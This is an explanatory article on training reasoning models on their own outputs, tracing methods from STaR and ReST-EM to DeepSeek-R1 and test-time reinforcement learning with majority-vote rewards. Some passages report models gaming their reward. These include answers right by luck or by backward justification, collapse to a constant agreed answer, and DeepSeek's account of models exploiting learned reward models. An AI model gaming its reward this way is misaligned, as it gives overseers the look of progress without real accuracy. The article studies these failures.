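# Self-play and self-generated training for reasoning models, and the external checks that keep it from drifting

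## How a model is trained on its own outputs

Self-generated training is a family of methods for improving a language model with text it produces. In the simplest version, people supply a set of problems, the model attempts each one several times, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In self-play, the model also writes the problems. Researchers apply these methods mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Most of this work is in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check many answers.

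Training a model on its own outputs addresses a shortage of worked solutions. Ordinary training by imitation needs solutions from human experts or from a better model, but expert labour is expensive, and the most capable models have no better model to copy, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues point out in *Absolute Zero* (2025). A model's own attempts cost far less, but many are wrong. The model's confidence in an attempt does not prove it right, so training needs another way to separate right attempts from wrong ones.

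### The training loop

A language model uses numerical weights to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It generates an answer by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities, so it can produce a different attempt at the same problem each time. A complete attempt, including its reasoning and final answer, is called a rollout.

Most of a rollout is chain of thought, the intermediate steps the model writes before its answer. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrate its value with the expression (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x, evaluated at x = π. GPT-4o and Claude, leading models at the time, never got it right when they answered directly. A model that works step by step can factor the denominator into x(x² − 1), cancel to reduce the first term to (x + 1)/x, and subtract 1/x to get exactly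 1. Xiang and colleagues favour the explanation that writing out the steps lets the model use more computation to reach the answer. They also observe that textbooks print finished proofs and leave out the search that led to them. A model's own rollouts can contain some of that search, which makes them useful training material even where human solutions exist.

One round of training has four steps. A dataset or the model itself supplies a problem. The model generates several rollouts for that problem. Something accepts, rejects or scores each rollout. An optimisation algorithm then updates the model's weights, and the next round starts from the updated model.

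The anchor is whatever accepts or scores the model's outputs. Here the term covers answer keys, programs that run the model's code, proof checkers, votes among the model's own rollouts, and whatever decides which self-written problems enter training. Papers use it more narrowly. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "reference-anchored" for rewards that rest on a stored target answer, and classes rewards from program runs and game results as "environment-grounded". An anchor is external when the model's own opinion does not determine it. Answer keys and other verifiers (procedures that test an answer, such as program runs and proof checkers) are external, but a majority vote among the model's rollouts is not, because the model casts all the votes.

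The simplest way to use accepted rollouts is fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Supervised fine-tuning normally takes questions with reference reasoning and answers, and adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. Training on accepted outputs follows the same procedure, but the program discards the rejected rollouts and uses the accepted ones in place of the reference reasoning and answers. STaR, a method from 2022, worked this way.

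Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can learn from the failures too. As Zhao and colleagues define it, the method needs only questions and correct answers. The model supplies the reasoning, a verifier compares its final answer with the correct one, and training maximises the average reward. Each rollout receives an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with a baseline. The next update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

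Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, uses the average reward of a group of rollouts for the same problem as its baseline. It calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting this average from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right rollout then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage rises to 2.65, so a right rollout has a stronger effect on training when right rollouts are rarer. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. PPO, an older algorithm, commonly gets its baseline from a second network about as large as the model, which GRPO does not need.

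*CoRPO* (2025) points out that this comparison rewards an answer for beating its group's average, which is different from being correct. The difference is harmless with a plain right-or-wrong reward, since a right answer never scores below its group's average, but it can do harm when answers get partial credit. In a group of eight wrong answers with unequal scores, the highest-scoring one gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely.

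GRPO's usual objective also includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, typically the model at the start of training. Because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct, it can slow a model's decline but also slows its improvement.

Researchers often report two measures. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k rollouts solves, and maj@k is the share for which the most common answer among k rollouts is correct. The two can differ widely. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts, but if it gives one particular wrong answer in four attempts out of ten, the majority vote will usually go to that answer. Training can therefore improve maj@k while pass@k stays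 flat or falls. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that probability concentrates on answers the model was already most likely to give.

Drift occurs when a model's answers, or the problems it writes, gradually move away from the purpose of the training. Collapse is the end state, in which the training reward is high or constant while real accuracy falls sharply. For example, a model rewarded for agreement among its own rollouts might come to answer "0" to every question. Its rollouts would all agree and earn the full reward, and only a test against known answers would reveal the problem.

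### The selection rule

A short calculation shows what training on accepted outputs strengthens and what it leaves alone. Sort the rollouts by some behaviour, such as the way the model arrives at its answer. Out of N rollouts, the number that show a given behaviour is N times its share, and the number that show it and also pass is N times its share times its pass rate. The total number of passes is N times the average pass rate. If the fine-tuned model reproduces the accepted set exactly, then

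new share = old share × pass rate ÷ average pass rate.

Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its rollouts and guesses in the other 80%, and that sound reasoning passes 90% of the time and guessing 20%. Of 100 rollouts, 18 sound ones and 16 guesses pass, so sound reasoning makes up about 53% of the accepted outputs. Training on those outputs raises the model's own share of sound reasoning to the same 53%, and a second round raises it to 84%. The overall pass rate climbs from 34% to 57% and then to 78% only because the model reasons soundly more often, since neither behaviour has become more reliable. A behaviour that never occurs gains nothing from this training, and one that occurs very rarely may be missing from the sample.

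The rule depends only on the anchor's verdict, not on whether the output is true. With a lenient checker that passes 95% of guesses, the share of sound reasoning falls from 20% to 19% in the first round and keeps shrinking.

Biologists call this formula the replicator equation, with types of organism in place of behaviours and fitness in place of the pass rate. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) describes how the equation matches Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In Bayesian terms, a behaviour's new share is the probability that a rollout shows that behaviour, given that the rollout passed.

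Some traits, such as a fondness for a certain phrase, have no bearing on success. Rollouts with the phrase pass as often as the average, so the fraction equals one and the rule leaves the phrase's share unchanged. However, the rule also does not reverse shifts from other causes, including chance. With 1,000 accepted outputs, a trait at 10% shifts by about one percentage point in a typical round, and later rounds build on the shifted figure. A phrase can also spread because it occurs more often in sound rollouts. If it occurs in 60% of sound rollouts and 10% of guesses, its overall share rises from 20% to about 36% after one round, even though it did not help to solve anything.

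*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports an experiment that passed an irrelevant, owl-related trait down three lines of models through training data consisting of numbers. After the first generation trained on such data, 100 of 180 test completions expressed the trait. After the tenth, 38 of 180 did, compared with none of 300 from the original model. The trait's signal in a probe of the models' internal activations fell more slowly than its visible expression. The selection rule doesn't account for this decay because it assumes perfect copying, while real fine-tuning loses something at each generation.

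Real training departs from the ideal in other ways too. Pass rates change as the model gets better or worse at each behaviour. A KL penalty pulls an irrelevant trait back towards its share in the reference model. Under the ideal rule, two behaviours with the same pass rate stay in proportion, but in gradient training the more common one can gain share because it receives more updates. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how the starting model can produce such "rich-get-richer" effects.

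The rule fails most clearly on response length. Under the rule, the average of any quantity changes by the covariance between that quantity and passing, divided by the average pass rate. If longer responses to a problem pass less often, responses should get shorter. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, observed the opposite. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. Longer responses to the same problem were on average less likely to be correct, yet mean length grew from 585 tokens to about 960 by the tenth step and passed 2,000 by the fortieth, while accuracy on held-out problems rose by 26.4 percentage points.

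Lin and colleagues attribute the lengthening to differences in how easily behaviours change. A small adjustment to the weights changes some behaviours much more than others, and gradient training favours the sensitive ones. The researchers split the covariance between length and reward into components along separate directions in the space of weights. In their formula for the initial change in length, each component is weighted by the model's sensitivity in that direction. Along one highly sensitive direction, the model reflects more and postpones its final answer. That component linked length with success and outweighed many weak components that linked it with failure. Damping the most sensitive directions in the calculation removed 85–87% of the predicted lengthening but kept 87–96% of the predicted accuracy gain, so much of the extra length was a by-product. Under a prompt that allowed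 only 32 tokens, the sensitive direction affected the answer's format, and the same algorithm cut responses from about 29 tokens to 8 within five steps.

The selection rule is therefore a good guide to what an anchor favours, but a weaker guide to what a model will do. Work on a fuller account is recent. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

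### Self-play before language models

Game-playing programs learned from their own play well before language models did, and the game itself provided the check. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced expert iteration in 2017 on the board game Hex. The expert is a slow tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game, and a fast neural network learns to imitate the moves it selects. The improved network then guides the search, making it a stronger expert for the next round. The loop resembles training on accepted outputs, with the search producing better moves than the network would choose alone.

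DeepMind's AlphaZero, from the same year, applied a similar idea to chess, shogi and Go. Its network estimated the best move and the likely winner. The program used no human games. It played against itself, searching ahead before each move, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices and the result of the game. The rules determined which moves were legal and who had won, and an equally strong opponent kept the games at the right difficulty as the program improved. Zhao and colleagues cite AlphaZero as a precedent for their Absolute Zero Reasoner, a language model that writes and solves its own programming tasks.

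In these games nobody has to invent problems, since play produces the positions. In 2018, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced asymmetric self-play, which gives the jobs of setting and solving problems to separate agents. One agent, Alice, acts in an environment, and a second, Bob, must then undo what she did or, if the environment can be reset, repeat it. Bob gets more reward for finishing quickly, and Alice gets more the longer he takes relative to her, so she does best with tasks that are short for her but hard for him. In current terms, Alice is the proposer, the role that writes problems, and Bob is the solver. Every task is guaranteed to be possible, because Alice has just carried it out in the environment.

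A language model that writes problems in an open domain loses these guarantees. Legal play in Go always leads to a valid position, but a self-written algebra problem may contradict itself or have several answers. Alice's assurance that a task can be solved is also lost, because a model can write a question that nobody can solve. The model's own answer may be wrong, and there is no final score to check it against. The proposer's reward does not fix these problems by itself. Yang and colleagues explain that rewarding the proposer for defeating the solver drives it towards unsolvable noise, while rewarding it for the solver's success drives it towards trivial questions. The purpose of training on Go is to win at Go, but a model can become very good at its own problems without improving at anyone else's. A code interpreter restores some of these guarantees because it can establish what a program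 prints, but it cannot establish whether the program was worth asking about.

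## 2022 to 2024: answer keys, from STaR to reinforcement learning

In early methods for language models, people wrote the problems. A dataset supplied questions and correct answers, and the model supplied only the reasoning in between. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, set the pattern. Questions with answers were plentiful, but few included worked reasoning, and templates could produce explanations only for tasks that already had a known general solution.

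### The STaR loop

STaR needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples that also contain a rationale, the paper's term for written reasoning that leads to an answer. The program puts these examples in front of each question, a technique called few-shot prompting, and the model imitates them by writing a rationale before it answers. The program adds the rationale to the training set if the answer matches the key and discards it otherwise. Nobody checks the rationales themselves. Zelikman and colleagues assume that those ending in correct answers are better than the rest.

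In a step the researchers call rationalization, the model then gets a second try at the questions it missed, with the correct answer marked in the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to explain why that answer fits. The program removes the mark before training, so the training text reads as if the model had found the answer unaided.

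STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint because the basic loop stalls. A question that the model never answers correctly contributes no training text, so progress ends when the model stops solving new questions. With the hint, the model samples rationales given both the question and the answer, and may produce one that it would almost never write from the question alone.

At the end of each round, fine-tuning starts again from the original pretrained model. The latest model only generates the next training set. Zelikman and colleagues chose this to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. *AdaSTaR* (2025), which presents a variant that adapts the choice of training questions, divides later methods based on STaR into those that reset to the original model each round and those that keep training the latest one.

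### Filtering as a policy gradient

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered dataset, but it approximates a standard reinforcement learning method, the policy gradient. Let p(r, a | x) be the probability that the model, given question x, writes rationale r and answer a. The reward, written 1[a = y], is 1 if a matches the correct answer y and 0 if it does not. The average reward on the question is

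J = Σ p(r, a | x) · 1[a = y],

where the sum runs over all possible rationales and answers. Improving the model means moving its weights in the direction that raises J. The derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, so that direction is

∇J = E( 1[a = y] · ∇ log p(r, a | x) ),

where E stands for the average over the model's own rollouts. The term ∇ log p(r, a | x) is the change in weights that makes a particular rollout more probable, and fine-tuning on that rollout pushes the weights in the same direction. The reward multiplies this push by 1 or by 0. A wrong rollout therefore vanishes from the average, exactly as if the program had deleted it from the dataset. It loses probability only indirectly, because the probabilities of all rollouts must add up to one.

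STaR departs from the formula in three ways. It uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, instead of random sampling. It makes many updates on one batch of rollouts before collecting new ones. It also uses rationalization, in which the model writes rollouts with a hint and then learns to produce them without it.

### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The simplest task was adding two numbers of one to five digits, using a scratchpad that records each digit of the sum and each carry. With few-shot prompting alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with rationalization raised that to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads. Rationalization also let the model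 learn several lengths at once, whereas without it the model generally did badly at one length until it did well at the length below. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, which it had never seen.

The other two tasks used ordinary language. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five options, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps.

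| GPT-J's training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, few-shot prompt with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the full method came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger. Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K, where it added usable rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions. Even with rationalization, the model found accepted rationales for only 28.7% of them.

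Part of the CommonsenseQA gain in the headline figures came from also showing the models the few-shot examples during fine-tuning. Without those examples, STaR reached 60.9% with filtering alone and 69.9% with rationalization added. Filtering alone barely beat direct fine-tuning, so rationalization accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

The researchers also asked twenty crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the few-shot one. They were 74% more likely to prefer it to a human-written rationale, but Zelikman and colleagues do not take this as evidence of human-level reasoning. The human rationales came from a poor crowdsourced collection in which one irrelevant sentence about rivers and valleys appears more than 400 times.

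GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. STaR can only amplify a starting model's reasoning if that reasoning already succeeds more often than chance.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key checks only the final answer of a rollout. In five-way multiple choice, a model that ignores the question will pass about 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question raise that to about 30%. The problem is worse with fewer options. Suppose half of a model's rollouts reason soundly and are right 90% of the time, while the other half guess. Guesses then make up 18% of the accepted rollouts with five options and 36% with two.

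Zelikman and colleagues warned that two-way choices would confound their method, and a later experiment is consistent with that. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge which of two responses is better. Training only on rationales that led to the right verdict gave 67.4% accuracy, no better than the untrained model's 67.75%. A version that also learned from rationales behind wrong verdicts reached 73.9%. The experiment did not measure how many accepted rationales reached the right verdict by chance, so guessing is a plausible but unproven cause of the first result.

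The STaR paper gives examples of bad reasoning behind correct answers. Some rationales assume their conclusion. For example, one question describes a singer whose foot catches on a wire and asks what small thing he had. The model wrote that the answer must be something that would make the singer stumble, that he would stumble, and that the answer was therefore "stumble". Other rationales state something true but useless. When asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. All of these rationales passed the filter and could become training text.

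Rationalization can make the problem worse, because a model that knows the answer can always work backwards to a justification for it. Zelikman and colleagues also note that STaR amplifies any dataset bias that helps predict the answers, and that hints can lead the model to biased answers it would not have reached by itself. Checking answers against a key doesn't test the model's confidence either, and this kind of training can worsen a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

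Hints caused a stranger failure when they entered the training data. In some runs, the researchers dropped the few-shot examples from the prompt after the first round, and the model gradually got worse at rationalization. To preserve the skill, they included some hinted questions in training. The model then learned that the marked answer was always right and stopped connecting its reasoning to that answer. In one case it argued that people wait for flights at airports, then gave the marked answer, "train station".

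Dropping the few-shot examples also caused what the paper calls drift. With each round, the style of the rationales moved further from that of the ones the researchers had written. Keeping the examples in the prompt greatly reduced this. The researchers did not consider drift purely harmful, since a model that moves away from its first examples is less limited by their quality. They recommend keeping the examples when a consistent style matters, for instance to make explanations easier to follow, and dropping them when speed matters more.

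An alternative to hints is to sample more attempts at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and consistently got worse models than with no rationalization. At these temperatures, the model more often reached correct answers with incorrect reasoning. In arithmetic, where anyone can compare a scratchpad with the correct steps, the scratchpads degenerated into meaningless text and learning stopped.

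### More samples and a use for failures

A year later, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made higher-temperature sampling work. Their paper, *Beyond Human Data* (2023), introduced ReST-EM and applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers checked the solutions against known answers or with test programs, and kept at most ten passing solutions per problem so that easy problems would not fill the training set. Each round of fine-tuning started from the base model, as in STaR. ReST-EM did not use rationalization, because in preliminary experiments it substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

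The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first step defines a target distribution over solutions s to a problem x,

q(s | x) ∝ reward(s) × p(s | x),

and the second fits the model to that target. With a reward of 0 or 1, q is the model's own distribution with the failed solutions removed and the rest scaled up to total one. This is the selection rule again.

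Neither paper explains why sampling at a temperature of 0.7 harmed GPT-J and helped PaLM 2, but the rule suggests one reason. PaLM 2 was a far stronger model, so a larger share of its correct answers probably came from sound reasoning, and training amplified less text that was right by luck.

Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by about six percentage points for both the small and the large PaLM 2. Training on the models' own solutions also beat training on human ones, even when the researchers allowed only one solution per question from each source. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would have written itself. Sampling fresh solutions between rounds also helped, as three rounds brought the large model to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples brought it to 40.3%.

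Accuracy on the training problems rose with every round, but accuracy on the MATH test problems improved little after the first. On APPS, a programming benchmark with only 2,342 training problems, the second round lowered test accuracy, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Starting each round from the base model gave about the same APPS results as continuing from the latest model, but much better results on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data. The fine-tuned model also had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tried, usually by the most for a single attempt. This suggests that training partly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but also enabled it to solve others.

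Both methods discard incorrect solutions, which are most of what the model writes on hard problems. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a second model, called a verifier, while the generator still learns only from correct solutions. The verifier learns from pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other, measured against a fixed reference model. At test time the generator writes many candidate solutions, and the program returns the one the verifier assigns the highest probability. Unlike an answer key, the verifier only estimates whether a solution is correct, but it can be used on questions whose answers nobody knows.

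With Llama 2 and Code Llama models, three rounds of V-STaR raised test accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming over earlier self-training and verification methods. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the base 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K. Most of these comparisons give V-STaR 64 candidates to choose from and the generator a single attempt, so the gains include the benefit of extra computation at test time. V-STaR also beat majority voting, a fairer comparison because voting uses the same number of candidates, although its lead began to shrink beyond 64 candidates. Majority voting doesn't work for programs, because two correct programs rarely have identical text.

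Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to choose training data. The generator wrote 64 solutions to each programming problem, and of those that passed the tests, only the eight with the highest verifier scores went into the next round. This could have removed solutions that passed the tests by luck, but it gave no substantial gain. They tried it on only one task with one sampling scheme, so whether it can help remains an open question. In the standard version, the verifier plays no part in training the generator, so its mistakes cannot accumulate there.

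### Ordinary text as an answer key

*Quiet-STaR* needed no question set. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) observed that almost all writing leaves reasoning unstated, such as the steps missing from a proof. They trained a model to write a short hidden thought after every token of ordinary web text, and used the text that actually followed as the answer key. A small added network sets how much weight to give the predictions made with and without the thought.

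The model writes several thoughts at each position. The reward for a thought is

log-probability of the true next tokens after this thought − log of their average probability across the thoughts.

A thought earns a positive reward if it makes the real continuation more likely than other thoughts do on average. Because the reward varies in size, the model can learn from thoughts that help only a little, whereas STaR's answer key would give either full credit or none. The formula also penalises thoughts that do worse than average, but the researchers dropped these negative rewards because training was more stable without them. The model therefore learned only from successes, as in STaR, and the researchers accepted that this might bias the result.

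Quiet-STaR trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on web pages rich in mathematics. The model's accuracy when answering directly rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, though it was not trained on either benchmark. Training on general web text gave smaller gains. On average, the thoughts the model generated hardly improved its predictions. The benefit was concentrated on tokens that were hard to predict, such as the name of an applicable theorem.

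In several runs, scores on the two benchmarks eventually fell as training went on. The researchers suspect that the role of the thoughts changed over time, since nothing in the training tied them to answering questions. A thought can help the model predict the next words of a web page without helping it reach a correct answer. The researchers also could not confirm that the written thoughts reflect how the model reaches its predictions. The method is slow, because the model must write many tokens before each visible one. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) addresses this with a staged curriculum that ends in reinforcement learning, after which the model predicts text without writing thoughts.

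### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which returned to the plain answer key at a much larger scale. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from the company's 671-billion-parameter base model and skipped fine-tuning on worked examples. It wrote 16 rollouts for each question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, but did not judge the reasoning itself.

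R1-Zero was trained with GRPO, which gives a wrong rollout a negative advantage, so failures affected its updates directly. STaR gives wrong rollouts a weight of zero. The difference is smaller than it looks, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged over a very large number of rollouts. In a group of 16, however, the subtraction makes the update less noisy and lowers the probability of specific wrong attempts. GRPO's scaling also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. R1-Zero took fresh rollouts throughout its 10,400 training steps and kept updating the same model, whereas STaR restarted from the original model each round.

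During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew longer, it began to re-examine its own steps, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation.

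R1-Zero's results also came partly from its base model. The base model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose. GPT-2 had been too weak to start STaR's loop, but R1-Zero could already produce a great deal of reasoning when its training began, and training could use the answer key to select from it.

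R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since matching the answer key earned the same reward in any language. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first fine-tuned on thousands of examples with readable reasoning. They then added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The added reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

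For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, which are neural networks that score answers, because it had seen models exploit their weaknesses during large-scale training. It used them for general helpfulness, where there is no answer key, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because more steps risked the same exploitation.

### The supply of problems and answers

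All of these question-answering methods depend on problems that somebody has collected and can check. DeepSeek's reasoning data included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It contained no mathematical proofs, because their correctness was too hard to determine. For thousands of programming problems, the original tests were not public. The researchers had a model write new tests, removed those that correct programs failed, and kept those that exposed incorrect programs. This requires people's earlier submissions to check the tests against.

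Singh and colleagues describe the same requirement as a limitation of ReST-EM, since every new task needs its own problems and way of scoring answers. Xiang and colleagues responded with Big MATH, a project that aims to collect over a million mathematics problems with checkable answers. A larger collection postpones the shortage, but it does not help in fields such as creative writing, where answers cannot be checked against a key.

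In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had already suggested a way to run STaR with only a list of questions and no answer key. The model could attempt each question many times at a high temperature, and the program could then check a low-temperature attempt against the most common answer.

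## 2025: majority votes and training on the test questions

Later in 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues at Google tried a similar idea with a much larger model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Their paper, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), started from self-consistency, another name for answering by majority vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had found that the more a model's attempts agree, the more often the model is right. PaLM scored 56.5% on GSM8K with a single chain of thought and 74.4% with a vote. Huang and colleagues wanted to train the model on the better answers.

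PaLM wrote 32 rollouts for each training question. Without consulting an answer key, the program kept only the rollouts that ended in the most common answer. That answer served as a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has confirmed it. After fine-tuning on these rollouts, PaLM scored 73.5% on GSM8K with a single chain of thought, almost as high as the untrained model's majority vote, and 82.1% with a majority vote of its own. A single chain from the fine-tuned model beat the untrained model's vote on three of the six benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where it scored 93.0% against 90.0%.

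Wrong pseudo-labels did limited damage because fewer rollouts usually agreed on them. If a right answer wins with 28 of 32 rollouts and a wrong one wins with 9, the right answer contributes about three times as much training text. In a side experiment, PaLM wrote its own questions, with ten real ones as examples. Training on those raised its single-chain score on GSM8K to 66.2%, about 7 points below its score after training on the real questions.

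### Test-time reinforcement learning

In April 2025, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and trained on the questions of the test itself. Updating a model's weights on the questions it is about to answer is called test-time training. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 rollouts for a test question.
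2. The program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 rollouts.
5. The program moves on to other questions and returns to each one many times, with a fresh vote on every visit.

The program has no access to the correct answers until the final scoring, but the scores still differ from ordinary benchmark results because the model was trained on the exact test questions. Zuo and colleagues set 80 passes over AIME 2024, the competition that DeepSeek also used, with about 5,000 rollouts per question in total.

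The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of a single attempt before and after training. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
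| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

Most scores rose, many by a lot. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA and Mistral-Nemo on AIME. Mistral-Nemo's 0.8% is about four correct attempts out of 480, so its fall to zero means little in itself. But a majority vote will rarely select the right answer when the model almost never produces it.

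Difficulty also mattered within MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to learn from the harder problems.

Before training, though, the model in that experiment did worse on the easiest problems than on the harder problems of level 4, where it scored 32.5%. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, and training cut them to 624. It probably already knew how to solve many of these problems but failed to finish with a clean answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later applied Zuo and colleagues' method to the version of this model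 that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. That version scored 73.2% on MATH-500 before any test-time training, about what the base model scored after the same training, and then gained less than 5 points. Much of the 40-point gain in the table therefore seems to come from ability that ordinary training also brings out, although ordinary training needs labelled data.

Attempts to repeat the results have mostly succeeded. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the method on six Qwen models and four benchmarks, and all 24 scores improved, including those on GPQA. Their variant also trains on the model's rewordings of each test question, still using a vote to judge the answers. It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 54.0% to 61.5%. Wang and colleagues' results, from five models and six benchmarks, were more mixed. Of their 30 runs with the original method, 23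 ended above the starting score, 4 ended below it and 3 collapsed. In the worst of the four declines, accuracy on a set of mathematics questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. They scored each model after a fixed amount of training, which matters because majority-vote training can improve a model for a while and then ruin it.

### How a model can beat its own vote

After training, a single attempt was often more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, a set of 83 problems from American school competitions. Its average accuracy per attempt rose to more than 20 percentage points above what the original model achieved with a majority vote over 16 attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat its original majority vote over 64 attempts on every benchmark they checked.

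This is surprising because the votes are the only source of reward. If every question kept its first pseudo-label and training worked perfectly, the model would always give the answer that won the first vote, and its accuracy would equal that of the vote. Zuo and colleagues describe this accuracy as the limit of earlier self-training, including Huang and colleagues' method, although PaLM had already passed it on three benchmarks.

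To get past the limit, the model has to change its most common answer on some questions from wrong to right. Test-time reinforcement learning allows this because it takes a new vote each time it returns to a question. The reward on such a question reinforces the wrong answer, so the improvement must come from training on other questions, which updates the same weights. If a model learns to handle fractions more carefully on problems where its vote is right, it may start to get the right answer on another problem where errors with fractions used to make a wrong answer the most common.

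He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, looked at the two effects separately. They trained a small Qwen3 model on one problem at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 of 25 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. They then trained it, again one problem at a time, on six problems where the most confident rollout was usually wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right.

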